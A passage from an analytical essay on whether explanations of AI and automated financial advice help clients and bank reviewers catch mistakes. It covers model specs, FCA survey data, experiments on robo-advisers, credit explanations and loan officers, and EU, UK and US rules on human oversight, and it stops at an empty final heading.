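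OpenAI also wants its models to help people reflect without deciding for them. According to the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), a model should consider how a user might react if she learned a useful fact, noticed a consequence she had missed or took more time to think. For example, it might mention that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has made.

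Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an OpenAI example that comes close to prompting a check. A model comparing job offers may use priorities that the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows these assumptions so that the person can correct them. She can check them against what she knows about herself, but she would need other evidence to check what the model tells her about the employers.

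Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, relies more on character and less on rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for a piece of code without wanting to learn how to write it.

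None of these aims by itself requires a model to name something the user could check. A model could tell the woman with the savings that it is fairly confident, mention a drawback of fund B and leave the choice to her without referring to the fee schedule. The answer would be honest and the decision would be hers, but she would have no better idea of where to look for a mistake.

The companies that build products on these models also influence what users see. They can direct the model within OpenAI's limits, so a savings company could presumably ask for short answers or for a link to every fee schedule. OpenAI has also removed most of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that answers should suit each user's preferences. It still expects objectivity, and Infobae reports that a model should not adopt a slant merely because the user seems to want it. But the answers users prefer may not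 help them most, since people in the meal experiment tended to catch the most errors with the designs they liked least.

Models do not always follow these rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the updated document. *SpecEval* (2025) uses models as judges to test how well other models follow their developers' published specifications. This kind of test can assess what a model writes but not whether a reader then checks anything. Mowshowitz also criticises many of OpenAI's new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about difficult cases. One difficult case would be a user who says she is in a hurry and only wants the name of a fund.

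### One recommendation written in two ways

A model could apply several of these findings in a single answer. Suppose the woman has £50,000 in fund A, and that fund B charges 1% on any money withdrawn in the first three years. A persuasive recommendation might read:

> Moving to fund B is a smart choice for your retirement. It tracks the same index as fund A but charges much lower fees, so more of your money stays invested. Even a small difference in fees adds up over twenty years, which is why so many long-term savers choose low-cost funds.

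This could all be true, but a model could write nearly the same paragraph about a fund that was a bad choice for her. It contains no figure that she could compare with a document. A version designed for checking might read:

> I suggest moving from fund A to fund B. Fund B charges 0.2% a year and fund A charges 0.9%, a difference of £350 in the first year on £50,000. Both rates are on the first page of the funds' fee schedules. The strongest reason against moving is that fund B charges 1% on withdrawals in the first three years, and I don't know when you will need the money. I suggest checking the withdrawal charge in fund B's schedule before you decide.

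She can now work out that if she withdrew everything after a year, she would pay the £500 charge to save £350 in fees. After two years she would have saved about £700, so she would be better off even after paying the charge. The decision depends on when she will need the money, which she can predict more accurately than the model can.

Each change has some experimental support, but none of the experiments tested quite what this version does.

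| Change | Closest evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Give the decisive figure | Highlighted paths helped people reject wrong exits from large mazes (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | A path through a maze is easier to verify than financial advice |
| Name its source | Links reduced agreement with wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | An explanation reversed most of the improvement |
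| Give the strongest reason against | Reasons against an answer reduced overreliance when trust was high (Srinivasan and Thomason) | They worked less well when people always saw them |
| Name one thing to check | A general reminder improved discrimination on logic questions (Bo and colleagues) | It named no particular check, and people had nothing to check against |

No one has tested the four changes together either, and they could interfere with one another, as explanations and sources did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. The second version might also reassure her too much, because if the model mentions a withdrawal charge without being asked, she may assume it has mentioned everything else that matters.

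Naming one thing to check makes that check easier, but it may draw attention away from other mistakes. Suppose the model is right about the charges but wrong that the two funds track the same index. She opens the schedule, finds the 1% withdrawal charge in the place named in the advice, and becomes more confident in the advice even though it is wrong about the index.

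## Clients who receive automated financial advice

Automated financial advice comes in several forms. A robo-adviser uses a client's stated goals and attitude to risk to recommend a portfolio or manage one for her. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT answers her questions using whatever she chooses to tell it. Some assistants also connect to her accounts, and the most advanced can move her money.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, commissioned a survey of 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* reports that 16% of respondents used AI for at least one personal finance task. Of these users, 72% used it to summarise or explain information, 61% asked it what they should do, and 14% gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. People facing harder choices used AI more, including around a third of those shopping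 for pensions or investments and nearly half of the small group seeking debt advice.

Other estimates differ widely. The FCA counts a fifth of UK adults as 11 million people, so 16% is about 9 million. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* gives a Lloyds Bank estimate of more than 28 million over a year. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) cites two US surveys. In one, 51% of consumers had used AI for financial advice or information. In the other, 18% of adults who had sought financial guidance in the past year had used AI for it. The wording of the questions probably explains much of the gap, since a person who once asked a chatbot what a pension is might answer yes to a broad question and no to a narrow one.

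In *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)*, the FCA expects AI to start transactions and carry out decisions within agreed limits. A fifth of the people surveyed said they would definitely or probably use such a system, compared with 36% for one that only made recommendations. A client who lets a system act alone has to do her checking when she sets the limits, because she hears about each transaction only afterwards.

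### How accurate the advice is

In September 2025 the UK consumer organisation Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. These scores cover all five criteria and all the subjects, so they do not measure how often the financial answers were right.

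One question contained a deliberate mistake: "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?" The allowance for these tax-free accounts was £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. In Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, a writer found that ChatGPT used out-of-date interest rates, changed its answer when asked the same question again, and assumed that every provider belonged to the deposit protection scheme. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* also says the tools often gave incomplete or overconfident advice.

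Developers have since replaced these models, and the newer ones probably make fewer plain errors about allowances. Missing facts are a more lasting problem, because a model cannot allow for a planned house purchase that the client has not mentioned. Kapadia and colleagues cite a finding by Choukhmane and colleagues that language models' recommendations broadly follow established financial principles but are less reliable on subtler points that depend on a household's circumstances.

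### Why good results are weak evidence of good advice

A client may wait decades to find out how retirement advice turned out, and even then the result reveals little about the advice. Suppose one fund earns on average 1 percentage point a year more than another, and the gap between them varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each year is independent of the last, the chance that the better fund is ahead after n years is

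Φ(√n ÷ 5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 58% after one year, 67% after five and 81% after twenty. A client who chose the worse fund therefore has almost a one in five chance of being ahead after twenty years and concluding that she had good advice. She would need about 96 years of results before the expected gap reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

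Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Formal verification for roboadvisors* that people judge advisers by results. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much of it an online bank's adviser should invest. Each of four groups had a different adviser: a robo-adviser with no information about its quality, a robo-adviser with a certificate from a testing agency, a formally verified robo-adviser, or a human adviser.

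In formal verification, engineers write a requirement as a logical formula, such as that every risk-averse client gets a low-risk portfolio. A program then either proves that the requirement holds for every possible set of client answers or finds a case where it fails. The proof doesn't show whether a client's answers were accurate, but no client could test the system as thoroughly herself.

The proof had no significant effect on trust. Average trust was 3.04 out of 5 for the verified robo-adviser and 3.16 for the one with no information. People gave the verified system €56,020 on average and the one with no information €51,673, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They felt they understood the verified system better (3.30 compared with 2.95 out of 5), although its description contained little about how it chose investments.

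The participants then learned that five years had passed and that their money had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. Those told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those told of a loss. Some reaction was reasonable, since participants were told that the result came from the investment strategy as well as the market. But five years of returns are poor evidence of quality. The money was also imaginary, so people might invest different sums from their own savings.

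### What a client can check

Some claims in financial advice can be settled before the client acts, and others cannot.

| Claim | Where the client can check it | What she may still get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee and other charges | The fund's fee document | How much a small percentage costs over many years |
| Tax rules | The tax authority's website | Whether a rule applies to her |
| Deposit protection | The protection scheme's online checker | Whether her balance exceeds the limit |
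| Access to the money | The product's terms | When she will need the money |
| Stated risk | The fund's risk rating | How much she could lose, since ratings usually reflect past price swings |
| Future return | Nowhere | – |

A client can partly check whether automated advice suits her. She knows her age, debts and plans better than anyone else, so she can check whether the system has them right, but she may not know how much risk she can tolerate until she has lost money.

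Suppose the system recommends fund C to the woman with £50,000 in retirement savings. It explains that the managers buy profitable companies with little debt, and that such companies have held up well in past downturns. The explanation is true but omits the fund's annual fee of 1.2%. She assumes the fee is 0.2%, like fund B's.

If the fund earns 5% a year before fees, she will have 50,000 × 1.038²⁰, or about £105,400, after twenty years. With a fee of 0.2%, she would have 50,000 × 1.048²⁰, or about £127,700. She would see the difference if she looked at the fee document, but not if she reread the explanation, which contains no figure to question. Her statements may not alert her either, because the extra cost is only about £500 in the first year and ordinary market movements could easily hide it.

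The £22,300 she stands to lose is worth about £8,400 today if she discounts it at 5% a year. If she values the effort of opening the document at £10, she should open it even if she thinks there is only a one in 840 chance that the fee is this high.

From the fee, the client can work out how much more fund C must earn to match a cheaper fund. To match one that returns 5% a year and charges 0.2%, fund C has to return 6% before fees. Its managers might achieve that, so the fee alone doesn't show whether the fund is a good choice. The client can now ask what reason there is to expect that return, though she cannot check whether the fund will achieve it.

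A client could read the annual percentage rates (APRs) of two loans correctly and still choose the loan that costs more. In the experiment described in the FCA's *Navigating the disclosure trade-off*, many people assumed that the loan with the lower APR would cost less in total, but it can cost more if it lasts longer. Borrowing £5,000 at 10% costs about £1,310 in interest over five years, while borrowing it at 12% costs about £615 over two.

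### Whether clients notice poor advice

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell better language-model advisers from worse ones. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and analysed results from 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story, such as a cautious person who wanted regular dividends. An adviser built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed the participant about the investor's preferences and then discussed four shares. The participant ranked the shares, and the researchers calculated the correlation between this ranking and one based on an expert's scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

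When the adviser had no information about the investor's preferences, the average correlation between how much participants favoured the shares and how suitable the shares were was 0.11. When the adviser used what it had learned in the interview, the correlation rose to 0.31. That average combined a correlation of 0.48 when the adviser had understood most of the preferences with one of −0.23 when it had not, in which case participants tended to favour the less suitable shares.

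Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser that misunderstands a client can lead her to the wrong investments. That is plausible, but some participants confused basic terms such as growth and value shares. This confusion could have affected both the interview and the ranking, so the adviser may not have caused all the errors.

Participants thought the personalised adviser provided more of the financial knowledge they needed than the other adviser did. But they did not rate it significantly higher for trust, usefulness or understanding their needs, even when it had understood them well and was clearly improving their choices.

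In a second comparison, one adviser had an extroverted personality and the other a conscientious one. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks. Participants were more willing to use it (5.46 compared with 4.89 out of 7), although their rankings matched the expert's less well (0.12 compared with 0.26). The researchers find this worrying, but the evidence that the extroverted adviser gave worse guidance is weak. Rankings of four shares vary widely, and with about 30 people, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly 0.14. It is safer to conclude that people preferred the extroverted adviser but did not get better guidance from it.

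Kapadia and colleagues separated the style of advice from its content by writing advice on eight financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a professional planner and an online forum, with the same facts, main reasoning and recommendation in each version. Each of 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice, with a correct source label, a wrong label or none.

Participants rated the planner's style as clearer, better reasoned and more relevant than the AI style, by about a third of a standard deviation. They also rated it as less likely to mislead or cause financial harm. Labelling advice as an expert's made its source seem more knowledgeable, whatever the style. When participants compared all three versions of new advice, 47.4% ranked the planner's style first, 29.1% the forum's and 23.5% the AI assistant's. The planner's style was just as popular among participants who saw no labels.

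The researchers had checked the recommendations for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether a professional style makes clients more likely to accept bad advice. It probably does, since a language model can use a financial planner's measured tone for wrong advice as easily as for right advice.

### Explanations and errors in credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on consumers and explanations in finance. The 8,860 participants, all UK adults, saw the profiles of five imaginary credit applicants and an algorithm's decision on each. They earned money for correctly accepting or challenging the decisions, three of which were wrong.

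In one case, the algorithm used a debt collection record that did not match the applicant's profile, so participants could find the error with a single comparison. In another, it relied on only one factor. In the third, it ignored important information, including an income of £280,000. Participants saw one of four kinds of explanation. The percentages for errors are the share of participants who challenged the decision.

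| Explanation | Wrong data | Reliance on one factor | Ignored information | Felt confident about challenging errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data available to the algorithm | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| The factors it used and their importance | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| A combination of the two | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| The combination with the exact decision rule | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

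At least 94% of people in every group accepted the two correct decisions. Explaining more of how the algorithm worked therefore made people worse at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones, but more confident that they could. Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may hide an error, or may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. The second suggestion fits the large drop among people who saw the rule. Another possible cause is that only the first of the four kinds of explanation also listed the data that the algorithm had ignored. Every profile included the applicant's income, but the other three kinds of explanation drew attention to the factors the algorithm had used, much as the explanation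 of fund C draws attention to strategy and away from the fee.

More than nine in ten people caught the wrong data, which suggests that clients can make a simple comparison when both records are in front of them. But the woman considering fund C has to think of the fee document and find it before she can make the comparison.

### Whether clients check

Among people in the FCA survey who had used AI to choose a financial product, 62% to 80%, depending on the product, said they had checked its advice against information from the provider or another source. Only 14% to 25% said they had followed its suggestion.

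These figures are hard to reconcile with browsing records, in which people clicked a source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. People probably take more care over a mortgage than over an ordinary search. They may also overstate how much they check, and "other sources" could include a second chatbot.

None of the client studies described here recorded whether anyone opened a fee document or looked up a tax rule. The argument that explanations reduce clients' checking therefore relies on findings from other fields, chiefly the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues. The evidence that people check reliable systems less comes mainly from simulated cockpits and control rooms.

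Clients could check more than those participants did, because their own money is at stake. But seeing the system fail made people in the control room more careful, and clients lack that experience. A client who pays 1.2% instead of 0.2% may never see a failure, so nothing prompts her to look more closely at the next recommendation.

### What clients gain from explanations

Explanations can stop people from abandoning good advice after one bad result. Ben David, Resheff and Tron gave an early demonstration of this in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021). They had 449 people run a lemonade stand in an online game for small amounts of real money. Each day of the game, participants decided how many cups to make, then saw an adviser's recommendation, which they could accept or reject. The recommendations were equally good for every group, but the wording around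 them differed.

On the first day of advice, 73% of people took it when the text said the algorithm was 90% certain, compared with about 57% for the other wordings. The advice was then perfect until the seventh day of the game, when the adviser recommended ten cups and nobody bought any. The next day, the share of people taking the advice fell by 41% in the group with no explanation, by 16% where the text listed the data behind the recommendation, and by 21% where it stated the algorithm's certainty. These differences were only just significant.

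The adviser was accurate again afterwards, so people who gave up on it lost money. A real client who sells a sensible fund after one bad year makes a similar mistake, and explaining why prices fell might prevent it. But the texts in the game were only a few words long and contained nothing participants could check, so they might have kept people using a bad adviser just as well. Participants were also very willing to give up control. When they could let the algorithm decide without seeing its recommendation, the share using its advice rose to about 95%.

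Explanations can also teach people. In the credit experiment, 67% of people who saw only the available data could name the factor that mattered most to the algorithm, compared with 83% to 85% of those given the other explanations. A client who learns from one recommendation how fees compound can use that knowledge to judge the next fund without help.

An explanation can also support a complaint. If a lender refuses an applicant because of a debt collection account she never had, she can dispute the record only if she learns that the lender used it. Similarly, if the woman keeps the written explanation of fund C, she can show that it did not mention the fee.

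Clients who receive automated financial advice need someone who has to answer their complaints. UK consumers have no formal route to redress if they follow investment advice from a general chatbot, and only 40% of people in the FCA survey knew this. Among those who used AI for personal finance, 41% wrongly believed that at least one protection existed, compared with 21% of all consumers.

That belief can make checking seem less worthwhile. When the woman was considering fund B, a check that cost her £80 was worth £120. If she wrongly expects to recover half of any loss, the same check seems worth only £60, so she skips it.

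## Staff who review automated financial recommendations, and the rules they work under

Some financial firms have an employee approve each automated recommendation before it takes effect. This employee can usually see more of the evidence than the client can, and checking is part of the job. But the client or the firm bears most of the loss from approving a wrong recommendation, and the reviewer has other cases waiting.

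### One recommendation's route through a firm

Suppose the woman with the retirement savings gets her advice from a bank. The bank's system recommends moving her £50,000 to fund C and explains that the fund's managers buy profitable companies with little debt. The recommendation and explanation appear together in a reviewer's queue. The reviewer can open the fee document, which shows the 1.2% charge, and the client's answers about her plans with one click each. The reviewer approves or overrides the recommendation, and the bank stores the decision. Months later, an auditor looks at a sample of stored cases.

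Workload and rules about written justification can make the check a formality. A reviewer with 60 cases in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each. If reading the documents takes ten minutes, she can read them for at most 42 cases, and only if she approves the other 18 instantly. If she has to write a justification only when she overrides a recommendation, finding a mistake gives her more work than approving the case with one click.

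Pay matters because the reviewer doesn't suffer the client's loss. In the earlier model, a check is worth making if q × d × L is greater than c. Suppose 5% of recommendations contain a mistake like the one about fund C, which costs the client £8,400 in today's money, and reading the documents reveals it 90% of the time. The check is then worth £378 to the client. For the reviewer, L depends on what the bank does about missed mistakes. If audits find 2% of them and she loses £500 of her bonus for each one found, her expected loss is £10 per missed mistake and the check is worth 45p to her. If she values the ten minutes it takes at £3, she has no financial reason to check. If audits found 20% of missed mistakes, the check would be worth £4.50 to her and she would have a reason to make it.

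The audit can also become a formality if the bank files the system's explanation as the reason for approval. The auditor will then find a sensible argument for fund C in the record whether or not the reviewer opened the fee document.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two government examples. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to validate automated debt notices to welfare claimants, but their targets rewarded the number of notices, and many staff processed them without proper review. In Poland, advisers could override a system that sorted jobseekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

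### What professional loan officers changed

Reviewers sometimes check recommendations before accepting or rejecting them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers approved in 2024 at a Chinese company that lends to small business owners. For each application, an AI model analysed more than 20,000 variables and wrote a report recommending approval or denial, an amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigned each application to an officer, who met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, then made the final decision. Officers had to write down their reasons for every decision, including those that followed the AI.

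In 61% of the approved loans, the officer had overridden a recommendation to deny. The data exclude refused applications, so these overrides made up a smaller share of all applications. Still, these officers were clearly not just accepting the AI's recommendations.

The loan officers' changes raised the average profit per loan slightly, to 13,153 yuan from the estimated 12,109 yuan the company would have earned by following the AI. Most of the difference came from changes to loan size, and for about 43% of loans the officer's changes reduced profit. The figure for the AI depends on assumptions, because nobody could observe what would have happened under its recommendations. For applications the AI recommended denying, the researchers assumed that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the average rate.

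The officers' contribution varied with their working conditions and what they learned about borrowers. One standard deviation in the table is about 6.2% of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Difference in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.075 standard deviations |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.059 |
| Approval during the busiest hours | −0.038 |
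| Approval around a national holiday | −0.062 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in number of approvals | −0.114 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same town | −0.162 |

The company encouraged officers to compete on volume by showing their progress on a large screen in the meeting room. In July 2024 it began to give equal weight in their evaluations to the number of loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. Afterwards, what officers learned about borrowers' families and business prospects added more to profit, and shared home towns did less harm, but falling behind colleagues and working at busy times did more harm. Rewarding quality apparently did not remove the pressure for volume, which still counted for half of the evaluation.

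One result seems to count against checking. Officers' contribution was 0.078 standard deviations lower when they asked for documents that the AI had already processed, such as financial statements. Chen and colleagues interpret these requests as a sign of unreasonable distrust of the AI. But a careful reviewer would also ask for the financial statements, and officers may have asked most often about doubtful borrowers. The association was no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for all the other circumstances together. The company also gave every officer the AI's report, so the data can't show how its explanations affected checking.

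### Explanations that reviewers avoid or undervalue

Reviewers may prefer not to see an explanation if it could make a profitable decision look wrong. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. About 2,500 non-professionals recruited online acted as loan officers and decided how to treat two unemployed borrowers, one of whom an AI had classed as low risk and the other as high risk. They could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat both alike.

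Altiorem's research summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, reports that some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Many could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. People paid on repayment sought the prediction more often than people with a fixed bonus, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

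People paid on repayment were apparently avoiding learning that their bonus depended on a discriminatory prediction, rather than avoiding extra reading. The difference faded when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. It also almost vanished when he replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details. The study plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), describes these details as odd or even phone numbers.

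When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised a borrower for race or gender, participants were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to move towards treating the borrowers equally. These figures imply that the share who did so rose from about 18% to about 26%, still a minority.

Whether such overrides count as correct depends on the standard used to judge them. They went against the recommendations that maximised the lender's expected profit, but US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex. A bank that judged overrides only by repayment would record some of these as mistakes.

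Other participants could reduce the bonuses of people whose pay depended on repayment and who had followed a biased recommendation. They took an average of 13.3% of the person's earnings. The penalty was 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the prediction.

Chan's second experiment removed the conflict between fairness and profit. Participants predicted whether a past borrower, who had been out of work for two years, had repaid a loan that an AI had labelled high risk. They said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether the employment gap had caused the label. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate.

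This information made the explanation more useful. In an invented example, the employment gap causes half of all high-risk labels, heavy debt causes the other half, and 30% of borrowers in each group repay. A reviewer who knows nothing else should predict default. She will be right 70% of the time whatever caused the label, so the explanation doesn't help her.

Now suppose she learns that the borrower was studying, and that such borrowers repay 90% of the time if the gap caused the label but still 30% of the time if debt did. Without the explanation, her best prediction is repayment, which is right 60% of the time. With it, she can predict repayment if the gap caused the label and default if debt did, and she is right 80% of the time.

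After Chan's participants learned about the certificate, the amount they would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, when it should have risen. It rose, by 23.7%, only when a short tutorial took them through the reasoning. The loan officers in China learned similar facts when they met applicants, so they are the sort of reviewers who could gain most from knowing what caused a label. If they think as Chan's participants did, learning those facts may make them less interested in the explanation.

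*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment in which professionals were no better protected against a discriminatory system. The participants were 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. The bankers chose between two loan applicants 12 times and earned money according to how much an applicant they chose had repaid in an earlier game. Some had an AI that graded each applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. Only one of the AI's two versions used gender and nationality, and participants knew which version they had.

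Participants were equally likely to follow either version of the AI. The version that ignored gender and nationality reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because participants overrode it to suit their own preferences. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

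This doesn't necessarily contradict Chan's finding that revealing discrimination led to more overrides, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Chan compared people who saw different explanations of a prediction. In the professionals' experiment, everyone who had an AI saw the grades, so it can't show whether the grades made anyone more or less willing to follow the AI. The discriminatory version also predicted repayment more accurately (91.7% compared with 84.5%), so bankers who followed it were not necessarily making worse predictions.

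### Duties to explain and duties to check

A financial firm may have to explain a decision to someone, check that the decision is right, or both. Language models have made explanations very easy to produce, so a firm could meet a duty to explain a decision without anyone checking it.

| Rules | Duty to explain | Duty to check |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Give a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or tell her that she can ask for them | No review by a person required |
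| EU and UK rules on investment advice | Tell the client why the advice suits her | Make sure that the advice is suitable |
| US rules on investment advice | Disclose important facts and conflicts of interest | Have a reasonable basis for believing that the advice is in the client's best interest |
| EU data protection law | Explain the logic of solely automated decisions | Provide human intervention in such decisions if the person asks, unless a specific law provides other safeguards |
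| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Explain the system's role in a decision to the person affected | Assign competent people to oversee the system |

When US lenders refuse credit, they must give the reasons they actually used. A language model's plausible argument for refusing a loan would not be enough if the refusal had a different cause.

In investment advice, a firm's main duty is to recommend only what suits the client. The EU's investment services law, MiFID II, also requires the firm to find out about the client's knowledge, finances and aims. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility. In 2024 the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, warned firms that they and their clients could rely too heavily on AI. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Its Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it did not plan special rules for AI and would rely on existing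 ones, including its requirement that firms act to deliver good outcomes for consumers.

US regulators also apply general rules. Investment advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including robo-advisers, have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interest, and brokers must follow the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. FINRA, which oversees brokers, requires firms to supervise their staff's work and said in 2024 that its rules apply to AI as they do to other technology. The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in firms' use of predictive technology, but withdrew it in 2025.

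None of these investment rules specifies which documents a reviewer should open. The bank may have broken the rules if fund C is unsuitable for the client, even if its reviewer read everything, and the advice may meet the standard if the fund is suitable, even if nobody looked at the fee.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to enable those people to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

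In finance, the high-risk uses are evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or credit scores, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. Investment advice is not on the list, so Article 14 would not apply to the bank's review of fund C.

These duties do not apply yet, even for credit. An amendment postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

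Providers can also decide for themselves that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, for instance because it isn't meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that a system meant only to support a decision can still lead the reviewer to rely on it too much. This gap matters less for credit scoring, because the exception does not cover systems that profile individuals, and scoring a loan applicant normally involves profiling.

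Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

After a 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, a lender cannot safely assume that adding a reviewer avoids Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, take this to mean that a process is still automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation. Their reading is reasonable, but SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies, so it is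 less certain how the ruling applies to a reviewer who works for the same bank that runs the system.

Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a lender could comply with the AI Act's rules on oversight and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. It also allows more of these decisions than EU law does, with safeguards such as a right to contest them. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation and confirms a refusal after ten seconds might fail either test, but neither law sets a minimum time or lists the evidence a reviewer must examine.

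### Whether the law can make people check

Article 14 requires the provider to enable reviewers to stay aware of automation bias, but the provider controls only some of its causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the bank sets the reviewer's workload, training and targets. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers such as banks should share the duty because of Article 26, though this isn't explicit in the Act.

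Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will think they can meet their duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act by issuing a notice. A written prompt to verify made no significant difference in Skitka's flight simulation, and a paragraph in a manual would probably have even less effect. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to adopt measures that work. They want the technical standards being written for the Act to refer to current research on how people use AI.

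Enforcement would be difficult even on this reading. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong approval does not prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also miss some mistakes. An investigator would need to examine many decisions, and recreating the reviewers' work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who check the working conditions and records, for example to see whether reviewers approved cases too quickly.

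They add that the right answer is sometimes unknown. In one of their examples, a company that sells hiring software treats it as a sign of unfairness if a minority group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interviews, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. But the employer may still consider the process fair, and a court applying discrimination law might use another standard.

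This problem is serious for a refused loan, because reasonable people can disagree about whether the refusal was fair and nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid. It is much less serious for facts, such as Fund C's 1.2% fee. A regulator could establish that a bank's reviewers regularly missed high fees without deciding what a perfect recommendation would have been.

Pressure to avoid automation bias could also produce the opposite error, in which reviewers reject good recommendations. A provider might comply by making reviewers doubt every recommendation, and the bank and its customers would bear the resulting losses. Laux and Ruschemeier think the Act may reflect a preference for human autonomy, even if that leads to some mistakes of this kind.

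The EDPS paper focuses on practice rather than legal interpretation and lists four conditions for effective oversight: reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role. The reviewer of fund C has the first two. Whether she has the others depends on how her manager reacts to overrides and on what the bank pays her for.

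The EDPS recommends that automated systems explain their decisions, but warns that explanations can create false confidence, especially in unusual cases. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. When the AI was wrong and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. A bank whose system explains its decisions therefore still needs some way to find out whether reviewers are checking them.

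The EDPS also suggests having two people review important decisions, either one after the other or independently. If each reviewer misses 40% of mistakes and their misses are unrelated, only 16% of mistakes will get past both. But if the same persuasive explanation misleads both reviewers, nearly 40% may get past them. In Skitka's simulation, a second crew member made no significant difference. Independent review is probably safer than having the second person confirm the first one's decision, and it would be safer still if one reviewer saw the evidence before the explanation.

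### How a firm could measure checking

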